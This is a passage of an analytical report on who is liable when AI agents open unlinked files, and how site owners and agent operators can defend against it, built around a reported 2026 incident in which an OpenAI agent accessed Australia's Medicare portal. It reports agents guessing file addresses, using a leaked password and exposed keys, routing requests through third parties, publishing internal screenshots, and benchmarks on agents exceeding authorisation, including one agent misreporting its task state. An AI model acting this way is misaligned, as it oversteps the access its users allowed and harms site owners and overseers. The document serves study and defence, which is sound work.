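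This is a reason to distrust first announcements, including those about AI agents, but not to dismiss them all. The Medicare accusation is better supported than the three that collapsed, because Services Australia's own testers confirmed the vulnerability.

In these cases, people who knew that information was confidential were prosecuted only if they had also met some sign of a boundary in the system that held it. Cuthbert had asked a server to leave its public folder, and Laurelli had seen a page that required a password. What they knew about the systems was important in both convictions. National's staff knew that the Budget was secret, and whoever wrote the program that kept requesting the OBR's forecast probably knew the forecast was too, but neither was prosecuted.

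Only Germany's statute, of those in the table, draws that distinction, and prosecutors may have had other reasons for caution. Charging a news agency or an opposition party over an official's mistake would have been politically awkward, while Cuthbert and Laurelli had no comparable political standing. The six cases are also a skewed sample because they are all famous. People argue about a case for years when the law seems to have produced the wrong result, and they would probably never hear of someone who quietly pleaded guilty to opening a guessed address.

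## Who answers for an access that no person intended?

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's apology. According to the apology, the company had asked its model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". If that is right, nobody decided to run commands on the Medicare portal. The main computer offences in Australia and the United States require someone who intended the access, so a prosecutor would have to look elsewhere for that person.

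The AI agent can't be held legally responsible for the access, because it has no legal personality. It also isn't an agent in the older legal sense of someone who agrees to act for another. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus on this and quotes a 2006 statement of American law that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls AI agents tools. The label matters because an employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, but a tool commits no wrong that a court could attribute to its owner. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) therefore expects it to be hard to hold a company's founder liable for what the company's AI agents do.

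*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes this as a responsibility gap. In one of its scenarios, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by committing a crime that neither the user nor the developer could predict. The gap is probably narrower for guessed addresses, because someone can predict such access after the first few incidents.

### The user who set the task

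A user who tells an agent to try every likely file name in a folder intends the guessing as much as someone who types the addresses by hand. But most users only ask for a document, such as the March figures. They don't see the agent's requests or know whether it followed a link or guessed an address, so they lack the intention and knowledge that the offences require.

Krook would make users strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge. That seems harsh here because few people know that an agent might guess addresses, and fewer could stop it.

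The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity makes responsibility harder to assign, because the court treated the customer as the one who accessed Amazon's servers. If a court applied that reasoning to an agent that guesses addresses from a customer's own computer, the customer would have accessed the server without a guilty mind, while the company that knew the agent did this would not have accessed anything. US law also punishes someone who wilfully causes another person to do a criminal act, but that again requires proof of intent.

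In the Medicare case the user, the operator and the developer were all OpenAI, so it could not blame a customer.

### The operator who ran the agent

Prosecutors will rarely find an email from an operator ordering its agents to break in. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said an agent's own apparent intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". But Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked.

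Raj has the stronger argument on the main offences. Both section 478.1 of the Australian Code and the basic offence in the CFAA require intention, so recklessness is not enough. The CFAA does punish people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer first. The tiger analogy fits civil law better, where keepers of dangerous animals have long had to pay for the harm the animals do.

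A company has no mind, so courts need a way to decide what it intended. American federal courts use *respondeat superior*, under which a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that this still presupposes a guilty human. It cites the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018, where prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. When an AI agent opens an unlinked file, the person in the driver's position might be the junior engineer who started the agent.

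Part 2.5 of the Australian Criminal Code is broader. A court must attribute intention or knowledge to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can prove this through the board or a senior manager. The prosecutor can also prove it by showing that the company's culture tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes ordinary practice as well as policies.

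The prosecutor still has to connect the company with the physical act. Part 2.5 attributes to the company the acts of an employee, agent or officer within "his or her" authority, wording that seems to exclude software. The prosecutor would probably have to argue that the employee who started the run caused the access.

### An operator that learns in August and changes nothing

Suppose a company runs 10,000 research tasks a month. On 12 August an engineer reviews July's runs and finds that in 40 of them, agents tried one file name after another. In one other run, an agent used a leaked password to get past a login. She tells the head of research, who is busy with a product launch and changes nothing. In September the company runs another 10,000 tasks with the same model and settings.

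July's runs would be very hard to prosecute, since nobody knew. September's are different. If the rates stay the same and the runs are independent, the chance that no agent enumerates files is

0.996¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸

while the chance that at least one uses a leaked password is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Under the Australian Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The head of research didn't want any enumeration but was practically certain it would happen, which is arguably enough for intention. However, if the files the agents find are open to anyone, they aren't restricted data and there is no offence under section 478.1. The data behind the password is restricted, but a 63% chance of access to it is only a risk, and taking that risk is recklessness, not intention.

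If the company ran 100,000 tasks instead, it could expect about ten password cases, and the chance of none would be roughly 0.005%. A prosecutor could say the head of research knew that such a case would happen. The defence would reply that nobody could have named the site, the file or the day, and that we don't say a builder intended a worker's death just because he knew that someone would probably die if he built enough tall towers. The comparison is strong when the builder has taken sensible precautions, but the head of research took none. It isn't clear which argument an Australian court would accept.

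The head of research is probably senior enough that their fault also counts as the company's under Part 2.5. The company could avoid liability on that basis by proving due diligence, which would be difficult after it ignored a written warning. If the engineer's report had never reached anyone senior, the prosecutor would have to rely on the company's culture.

In the United States, a prosecutor might argue wilful blindness. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that this requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The argument fits a company that stopped reviewing its logs after August better than one that read them and carried on. A company that never looked at its logs may face the least risk of liability.

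The August warning would be very useful to a website owner suing for negligence, because it shows that the company could foresee what happened. Damage would be harder to prove. If an agent opens an exposed file and does nothing else, the owner's main loss may be the cost of investigating, and courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence. Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property, has a similar limit in California, where the state's highest court decided in 2003 that the visitor must have damaged the computer or disrupted its operation. Investigation costs count towards the $5,000 needed for a civil claim under the CFAA, but the owner must also prove that the access was intentional.

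Nothing public shows that OpenAI behaved like the company in this example. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. But Cable and colleagues saw signs of agent activity on urlquery.net as late as 16 September. If any of that activity came from OpenAI, what its staff knew by then would matter much more than what they knew in June.

### The developer who trained the model

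A developer that sells its model to other companies is less directly involved and may never see the guessed address. The best claim against it is that it knew what the model could do and released it without reasonable safeguards. The owner can't bring that claim under the CFAA, because the Act expressly excludes civil claims for negligent software design. The owner would have to use ordinary negligence or product liability law, and would face the same difficulty over damage.

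Criminal charges seem unlikely at present. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models with the intent to commit a crime, Tucker reports. An executive order of 2 June directs prosecutors to prioritize cases where people use AI to access computers illegally. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the order specifically mentions using AI agents to get data for a later crime, which is very different from looking up school statistics.

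Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to go further. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss, and that a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

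"Should have known" is a low bar for a crime. Any capable model can probably hack something, so most cases against developers would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill amends the CFAA and is aimed at hacking, so it might not cover an agent that only opens an exposed file. It also faces political opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Johnson (2026) also discusses possible action by the Federal Trade Commission in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, but concludes that existing law may offer no clear answer.

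### The site owner who left the file open

The owner of a server can't commit unauthorised access to it. The owner may have to answer to a privacy regulator or to people whose details it exposed, but if it exposed nobody's details, it may not be liable to anyone. The owner's carelessness doesn't excuse a criminal, but in a civil claim a court could reduce the damages it awards the owner to reflect the owner's share of the fault.

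The owner's choices can also determine whether the access was wrong at all. According to OpenAI's apology, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau had a public crime map tool that gave every visitor's browser the credentials it needed to request data. An agent used the tool and received settings, records of the system's jobs, and logs. That looks more like exposure than intrusion, since the bureau itself was handing out the credentials.

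In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to get survey totals from a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible this information should have been, and that this depends on the agency's policies. Under Australian law, a key that the system checks could well be an access control system even if someone has left the key exposed, so there is a stronger case for treating the Victorian data as restricted than the crime map's data.

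### Ninety-seven days

The public learned about the Medicare incident 97 days after it happened. Most of this timeline comes from Information Age, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, gives the dates when OpenAI told each agency.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| About 11 August | OpenAI discovers the incident in its records |
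| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia and tells Victoria's health department |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff first see the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the NSW crime statistics bureau |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the Medicare incident |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it; OpenAI tells AIHW |
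| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its apology |

The messages tabled in parliament show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the incident first.

Albanese complained that the warning came very late and that OpenAI had relied on a single email to a generic inbox. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age. In its apology, OpenAI said it had delayed because it needed to investigate first, an explanation Kwon later repeated in evidence. But the company conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner", Smalley and Greig report.

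OpenAI's use of the inbox is partly defensible, because Services Australia had set it up for security tip-offs. But tip-offs usually come from outsiders who have noticed a flaw. OpenAI was reporting what its own model had done with a flaw, and a company of its size could have telephoned the agency.

Its reason for the delay is weaker. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later the apology listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An owner needs to know quickly when credentials have been retrieved, so that it can replace them. A month of investigation had not made the notice accurate, and an earlier, vaguer notice would have let Services Australia start fixing the flaw in August.

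AIHW heard last because OpenAI had decided that the incident did not meet its criterion for disclosure, saying that the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may have been right for AIHW, whose data was apparently public anyway, but it is a bad criterion for files exposed by mistake. Opening such a file looks consistent with public access because anyone can do it, and the owner may be the only one who knows the file was never meant to be public. A company using this criterion might therefore not warn the owners who would learn the most from a warning.

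### Did any law require OpenAI to tell anyone?

Whoever was responsible for the agent apparently had no legal duty to report the access, at least as far as Services Australia was concerned. Data breach laws generally put that duty on organisations that hold personal information or handle it for others, and the agent seems to have obtained no personal information. Australia's critical infrastructure rules require those responsible for important systems to report attacks on them, but don't require the outsider who caused an attack to report it.

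Since January 2026, California, where OpenAI is based, has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to inform only a state office, not the website's owner. 葉 reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that no current law forces AI companies to report when someone hacks or misuses their frontier models.

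A website owner could try to argue that anyone who creates a danger must warn the people it threatens. Courts have developed that duty mainly in cases of physical injury, so applying it to a statistics portal would be a stretch.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records. If the reporting deadline runs only from the day a company discovers an incident, a competitor that never reviews its records avoids that expense and has nothing to report. A reporting duty therefore needs to include some duty to review records. It also needs a threshold, or owners will receive many notices about agents that only read a public page.

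### What the European Commission is considering

Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to one that regulators might use against agent operators. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's access to three unnamed organisations, but apparently not the Australian websites.

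Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has asked whether the incidents affected any organisation based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

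The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from part of the exemption. The Commission could argue that this covers an agent that escaped onto the live internet. The companies would answer that the phrase means a planned product trial, and that an escape is an accident. The case for exemption would be even stronger for the Medicare model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

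## What can site owners do?

Site owners control what their servers send, though not who visits or what an agent's model has learned about file names. If a server sends a file only to authorized users, guessing its address won't give anyone else access. Most other measures only make guessing slower or easier to notice.

| Measure | One good guess | A long run of guesses | A leaked link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
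| Access control on the file | Stops it | Stops it | Makes it useless to strangers |
| Keeping the file off the public server until release | Stops it | Stops it | Makes it useless until release |
| Long random link with an expiry date | Stops it | Stops it | No protection until the link expires |
| Rate limit | No effect | Slows it | No effect |
| Alarm on "not found" answers | No effect | Often reveals it | No effect |
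| Decoy file | Seldom reveals it | Often reveals it | No effect |
| robots.txt | A request only | A request only | A request only |

### Checking permission for every file

Security specialists call guessing the addresses of unlinked files "forced browsing". OWASP, a foundation that publishes free advice on web security, describes it in *Forced browsing* as an attack that aims to find and open resources a site doesn't refer to but still makes accessible. This description helps owners see what to defend against, but a visitor who does what it describes hasn't necessarily broken a law.

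MITRE's *CWE-425*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the problem to developers' false assumption that visitors will reach a file by one route through the site. Developers therefore check permission along that route but not at the file itself. One of MITRE's examples is a document-sharing tool that left hidden folders out of its listings but sent the files inside to anyone who requested them.

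The remedy is to check permission each time someone requests a restricted file. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate gave the same advice in July 2023 in *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*. They also recommended that software refuse access by default, so that outsiders can't open a file if a developer forgets to write a rule for it. The agencies were mainly concerned with sites that look up a record by its number without checking whose record it is. Two of their three examples are recognisably First American's documents and AT&T's iPad page. The advice predates the agents of 2026, but the check works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request.

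"Every request" has to include requests that visitors aren't expected to make. A login page elsewhere on a site doesn't protect an open address like the one Martin found in the Medicare portal's code. Disguised requests need the same check. CISA advises owners to decode an address fully before checking it, and to make sure the software behind the check decodes it the same way. A filter that did this would have recognised "F%2561cts" as "Facts" on the UN trade statistics portal. The agencies also suggest rejecting numbers outside the expected range, which would block requests for state number −1 or 999.

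A simple way to protect private files is to keep them out of the folder that the web server shares. In *Brute Force Predictable Resource Location/Insecure Indexing*, OWASP recommends this for uploads, configuration files and anything else the server doesn't need to send directly. A separate program checks the visitor's permission before fetching a file, so guessing the file's path isn't enough to get it.

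All this is easier to build into a new site than to add to an old one. CISA says these flaws are hard to prevent outside the development process, because every site uses its data differently and no single piece of software fixes them all. A small agency that bought its website years ago may depend on the supplier to make the changes. A statistics office doesn't want a login on reports it has published, so its main problem is protecting them before publication.

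### Drafts and release times

On 26 March 2026, *Fortune* told Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that strangers could open unpublished files from its website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) puts the number of files at close to 3,000. Many were discarded banners and logos, but others described an AI model Anthropic had not yet announced and a private retreat for the heads of large European companies.

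The content management system (CMS) for Anthropic's website required no login and made every upload public unless someone marked it private. It also returned information about its files to anyone who sent the right request, so giving the files long, random names probably wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic secured the files the same day and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration".

People will always forget settings, so site owners can limit the harm by making uploads private by default. If an employee then forgets to make a picture public, it will be missing from the page and someone will soon complain. When uploads are public by default, forgetting to change the setting exposes a draft while the website looks normal.

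An organisation that publishes to a timetable can keep each file off the public server until its release. It can still use predictable names like march.pdf, because an early visitor will find nothing there. Uploading a large report at the busiest moment of the month may go wrong, so staff can upload it early to a private folder and have the server make it public at the set time. They should test this arrangement, because the Office for Budget Responsibility relied on its software to do the same job and it failed. Before release, someone can take a few seconds to request the exact address from a phone that isn't logged in to anything.

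A page's address can reveal confidential information, such as the name of an unreleased product. Nolan recounts that in 2018 a sitemap on Apple's website included the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Requiring a login on the product pages would not have kept those names secret. A 403 response can also reveal a name by confirming that a page exists, so site owners have good reason to return a 404 for the pages of unreleased products.

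### Links that nobody can guess

CISA tells developers to replace names and numbers in web addresses with long random identifiers, but not to use those identifiers for security. OWASP calls them security through obscurity and says developers should also check permissions.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if the random identifier backs up an access check. First American's developers left out the access check. Had the addresses been random, a customer could still have opened their own document without logging in, but could not have found a stranger's by changing a digit. A company that holds customers' records should have both protections. For a folder shared with two outside colleagues who have no account, a random link may be the only practical option, and it works as long as they don't pass it on or leak it.

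Shared links can spread further than intended, as Claude users found out in August 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, describes shared conversations that appeared in search results, some reportedly containing home addresses and the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves", and that it did not give search engines a list of them.

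That may well be accurate. Presumably users, or the people they had sent the links to, had posted them somewhere public. But someone who shares a conversation with a colleague doesn't necessarily want it in a search engine. A site can separate those two choices by putting a "noindex" label on shared pages unless the user asks otherwise. Schneier takes the company's position to be that the exposure is not its problem, and that reading seems fair. Anthropic's answer deals with guessing links, which nobody had needed to do.

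Links also leak in more ordinary ways. For example, a cautious recipient might make an odd-looking link public by pasting it into urlquery.net to check that it's safe.

Expiry dates keep leaked links from accumulating. Suppose a service creates 1,000 links a week and users post one in every thousand somewhere public. If links never expire, about 104 leaked links still work after two years. If they expire after a week, only about one works at any time. Expiry doesn't remove copies that an archive or a reader has already made, so an exposed wallet key needs replacing even if the link has expired.

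### Sixty requests a minute

Servers usually apply a rate limit to each IP address separately. Suppose the statistics office allows 60 requests a minute from each address, and someone tries all 72 possible names for a year's monthly reports.

A simple program sending 2.6 requests a second would normally need about 28 seconds to send all 72 requests. Under the limit of 60 requests a minute, it sends the first 60 in 23 seconds, waits for the next minute and then sends the other 12, finishing in about 65 seconds. A program that sends one request a second never reaches the limit and finishes in 72 seconds.

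The limit has more effect on a sweep like the one at the US Department of Education, where agents sent more than 200,000 requests in a day. At 60 a minute, 200,000 requests take

200,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 3,333 minutes,

or nearly 56 hours. In the first day the server would answer 86,400 and refuse the rest. This assumes that all the requests come from one IP address. Spread evenly over three, they arrive at about 46 a minute from each, and the sweep fits into a day without a single refusal.

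Agents have already routed requests through third-party services, according to investigators at Asymmetric Security quoted in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). The requests then reach the server from the service's IP address. An owner could block the service, but if it is a web archive, the block also stops it from preserving the site's public pages.

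A rate limit may barely affect a slow scan. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reports that the requests were made over three months. The UN site refused 82 of them, or about one in 200, for coming too fast.

An alarm triggered by requests for missing files catches some of the guessing that gets past the limit. CISA recommends learning a site's normal traffic patterns and notes that 404 and 403 errors often accompany enumeration. OWASP suggests responding to a spike in these errors with a CAPTCHA or a similar obstacle.

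Suppose an alarm alerts the office, and the server blocks the visitor, after one IP address receives 20 "not found" answers within ten minutes. Of the 72 possible names, 12 lead to reports and 60 don't. A guesser who tries them in random order reaches the twentieth miss after about 24 requests, having found about four reports. The block protects the other eight, which is much better than the rate limit did, but it may not protect the March report if that was the office's main concern.

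A search for March alone takes at most six requests and produces at most five misses, too few to set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold to five would catch the one search in six that tries the right name last. The alarm would then also go off whenever an ordinary visitor opened an old page with five missing pictures.

| What the guesser does | Requests | Limit of 60 a minute | Alarm at 20 misses in ten minutes |
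| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the March address from earlier reports | 1 | No effect | Silent |
| Tries every spelling and folder for March | Up to 6 | No effect | Silent |
| Tries every spelling and folder for the year | 72 | Adds less than 40 seconds | Goes off after about 24 requests |
| Sweeps a large site from one IP address | 200,000 | Stretches it to 56 hours | Goes off if wrong guesses return errors |
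| Sweeps it evenly from three IP addresses | 200,000 | No effect within a day | Goes off if wrong guesses return errors |

The condition in the last two rows matters because many data services return an empty table and a 200 code for a wrong number, so their owners would have to count empty tables too. The ten-minute window can also miss slow guessing. The program that requested the British Budget forecast every 60 to 90 seconds would have produced at most ten misses in that time, but an alarm that counted misses over a whole day would have caught it.

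A rate limit can't stop a guesser who has only a few names to try, and a guesser who is patient or has several IP addresses can get around it. Language models make guessers with only a few names to try more common. To stop an agent that needs only one request, the owner has to restrict access to the file.

### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that no page links to and nobody needs. Almost anyone who requests it is guessing, so the owner doesn't have to pick a threshold. A decoy called backup.zip would catch visitors working through a list of common names. One placed where Git keeps its records might have caught the agents that probed Climate Reanalyzer.

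An agent that infers file names from a site's own pattern won't request a decoy called backup.zip. The decoy has to fit the pattern, and the easiest choice is the address where next month's report will appear. The owner should put a short notice there saying that the report isn't out yet. The decoy shouldn't contain made-up figures, because somebody might publish them.

Decoys only detect guessing, and they miss an agent whose first guess is a real file. A request for next month's report could also come from a journalist checking early. Still, a decoy can provide evidence that ordinary logs lack, because if the owner has never shared its address, the visitor must have worked it out or found it in a list.

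### Why robots.txt is only a request

Robots.txt doesn't block access to files, because the server doesn't enforce it. A crawler downloads the robots.txt rules, checks them against the address it is about to open, and either continues or stops. If it continues, the server sends the file as usual. The standard, RFC 9309, states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules.

If an owner adds the line "Disallow: /budget-2027-draft/" to robots.txt, obedient crawlers will stay away, but anyone who reads the file will learn that a draft budget exists and where to find it. Because a rule covers every path that begins with the listed text, the owner could instead write "Disallow: /files/" and put the draft folder inside that one. This reveals less but still doesn't block access. Koster and colleagues direct owners to authentication instead.

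A crawler may rely on a saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a rule an owner adds on the morning of an upload might not take effect until the next day. If robots.txt is missing and the server returns a 404, the standard lets crawlers open anything on the site.

Robots.txt can undo other precautions. A search engine has to open a page to see its "noindex" label, so the label has no effect if the crawler obeys a "Disallow" line in robots.txt and never opens the page.

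A robots.txt file is useful for steering well-behaved crawlers away from duplicate pages or slow searches. There is little reason to think it would have held back the agents of 2026, since Cable and colleagues found that they sometimes violated explicit usage policies. Owners can also use the file to detect disobedience by listing a decoy folder in it, because a visitor who opens that folder has very probably read the file and ignored it.

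### Finding what is already exposed

Unlike anyone guessing addresses, site owners can list their own files. An owner can find the unlinked ones by running a crawler over the site and comparing the addresses it reaches with the contents of the public folder. Any file the crawler didn't reach is unlinked. Many of these will be old pictures, but the rest may include old drafts and a forgotten backup.

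CISA also recommends regular penetration testing and cautions that some automated scanners can't detect missing permission checks. Its advice to give outsiders a way to report flaws is worth following too, provided that staff read the messages promptly. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours.

Site owners who inventory their own servers won't find files that employees' AI agents have put elsewhere. In *PixelLeak* (September 2026), the security company Glow describes finding more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 public repositories (project folders). Images from one manufacturer showed a utility company's billing records.

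The agents were trying to help with an ordinary task. Developers had asked them to change how a screen looked and attach pictures for colleagues to review. GitHub lets people attach pictures through a web browser, but the agents worked through typed commands and couldn't use that feature, so some of them put the pictures in a new public repository.

Glow reproduced this with a coding agent from Anthropic and a toy version of the game Minesweeper. The agent worked out that GitHub fetches such pictures without logging in, so pictures from a private repository would appear broken to the reviewers. It concluded that it had to host them elsewhere, so it made a public repository for them. Its reasoning about the pictures was sound, but it didn't consider who else could see them.

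Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software vendor had saved the method as a reusable skill. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were weeks or months from release. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots under a standard tag, so a stranger who knows the tag hardly has to guess the address.

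Glow sells security products, and outsiders can't easily check its totals because it doesn't name the organisations. But the lab test makes the explanation credible, and any owner can use the detail about where the images were. In 93% of cases, they were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, which an audit of the company's official GitHub account would miss. Glow advises starting with everyone who has contributed to the company's private code, including people who have since left, and not relying on scanners that can't read images.

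*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) relays the advice that, to prevent new leaks, a company's security team should decide whether agents may work unattended, rather than each developer. Deleting screenshots that have already leaked may not be enough. If one shows a password, the owner also has to change the password.

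## What can the makers and operators of agents do?

The company running an agent can check each address the agent requests against what the agent has read, and so catch a single well-informed guess that gets past a site's rate limits and alarms.

### How often do agents overstep?

A developer can test whether agents guess file addresses by giving them a task, adding an obstacle and watching what they do. Jha, Triedman and colleagues came closest to doing this in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026). They asked agents to fetch a file from an academic's personal website and made the address return a 404 error. They used copies of ten real sites so the agents' traffic wouldn't reach the originals.

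An operator's choice of harness apparently has a large effect on how an agent behaves. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out the actions it chooses. Researchers ran the same model, GPT-5, 120 times in each of four harnesses and counted the runs with "web reconnaissance" of medium or high severity, a category that includes enumeration but also scraping unrelated pages. They found none in Claw Code, 18 in Codex, 49 in Magentic-One and 83 in HAL.

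Before the main study began, one agent got a 404 error and wrote a script to try variants of the address. It then read every text file in the academic's public code projects, including a safety test that contained requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and campus security eventually became involved.

Other groups tested overstepping more broadly. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking the client's stated rules. Two of the tasks involve finding hidden addresses. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each tempting shortcut with a slower route that the agent is allowed to take. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

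| Test | Could the agent finish within the rules? | Runs in which it overstepped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jha and colleagues, 404 test | No, the address returned an error | 0% to 69%, across four harnesses |
| Caldwell and colleagues | No | 13% to 66%, across eight models |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes, on most tasks | 3% to 61%, across 13 models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 10.5% to 26.6%, across 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting |

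These rates don't show how often agents do this in everyday use. Caldwell and colleagues call theirs an upper bound because their agents had no permitted way to succeed. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents took the shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, which must raise their figures.

Tests have given mixed results on whether more capable models overstep more often. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped least, but it finished only about a quarter of its tasks, so it may have been too weak to overstep more often. Caldwell and colleagues, however, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and also kept to the rules much more often. That suggests developers can train for restraint without giving up ability. Letting models reason for longer doesn't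 seem to help. Zhang and colleagues measured 19.3% overstepping at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

In one task, a user asked the agent for the current quarter's target figure from its workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and then ran out of steps.

A developer could adapt the 404 test to measure guessing. It could put next quarter's table on a mock site without linking to it, then count how often agents request it, how many names they try first, and whether they tell the user what they did.

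The results so far are a good reason to enforce the limits in software outside the model. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested such software on groups of agents sharing one system. The software blocked the forbidden actions and prevented most of the harm when the agents had a permitted way to succeed. An agent could still misreport the state of its own task to put another agent at a disadvantage.

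### Opening only addresses the agent was given or found

Under an address-source rule, an agent may open an address that it found or that someone gave it, but never one it made up. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude models read web pages, describes a strict version in which Claude can open an address that the user typed, a search returned or an earlier page contained. The tool won't open an address that Claude composes, even with a program it wrote.

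Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent leaks. A malicious page could get an agent to request an address with the user's private information added to the end, which the site's operator could then read in the server logs. An agent that can't compose addresses can't easily leak data this way.

The rule also stops nearly all guessing through this tool, because the agent composes a guessed address itself. It doesn't stop the agent from opening an exposed file if a search result or another page reveals the address. By default, the tool also accepts addresses supplied by the operator's own software, though a later version of Anthropic's documentation includes a setting that excludes them. The rule covers only this tool, so an operator who also gives the agent a general web browser needs the same check there.

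The main drawback of the strict rule is that it stops agents from composing addresses even on sites whose owners want visitors to do so. For example, a statistics office may publish instructions for programmers to get a table by putting its year and region code into an address.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different check, also meant to prevent leaks. OpenAI keeps an index of addresses that its crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has seen on the public web. An agent can automatically open an address that is in the index. Otherwise, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets them decide. The check applies in OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research agent, according to the company's account of its defences against malicious instructions.

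This version of the check suits unlinked files rather well. An agent that guesses the address of an old annual report can probably open it, because the crawler is likely to have seen it. The agent probably couldn't open an unreleased draft, which is unlikely to be in the index. But crawlers also find files that were exposed by mistake, as they did with St. Joseph Health's patient records, and the check would allow the agent to open those too.

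The warning that an address may contain information from the conversation is less useful, because it doesn't help users judge whether a file is unpublished. Someone waiting for a figure will probably click "open". OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can train people to click through them. It also says in its help pages that ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to a site that has opted out of being catalogued, so people who visit such sites will see many warnings.

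OpenAI published its account in January, five months before the Medicare incident, but the check may not have applied to the internal model involved.

### Reading saved copies instead of the live web

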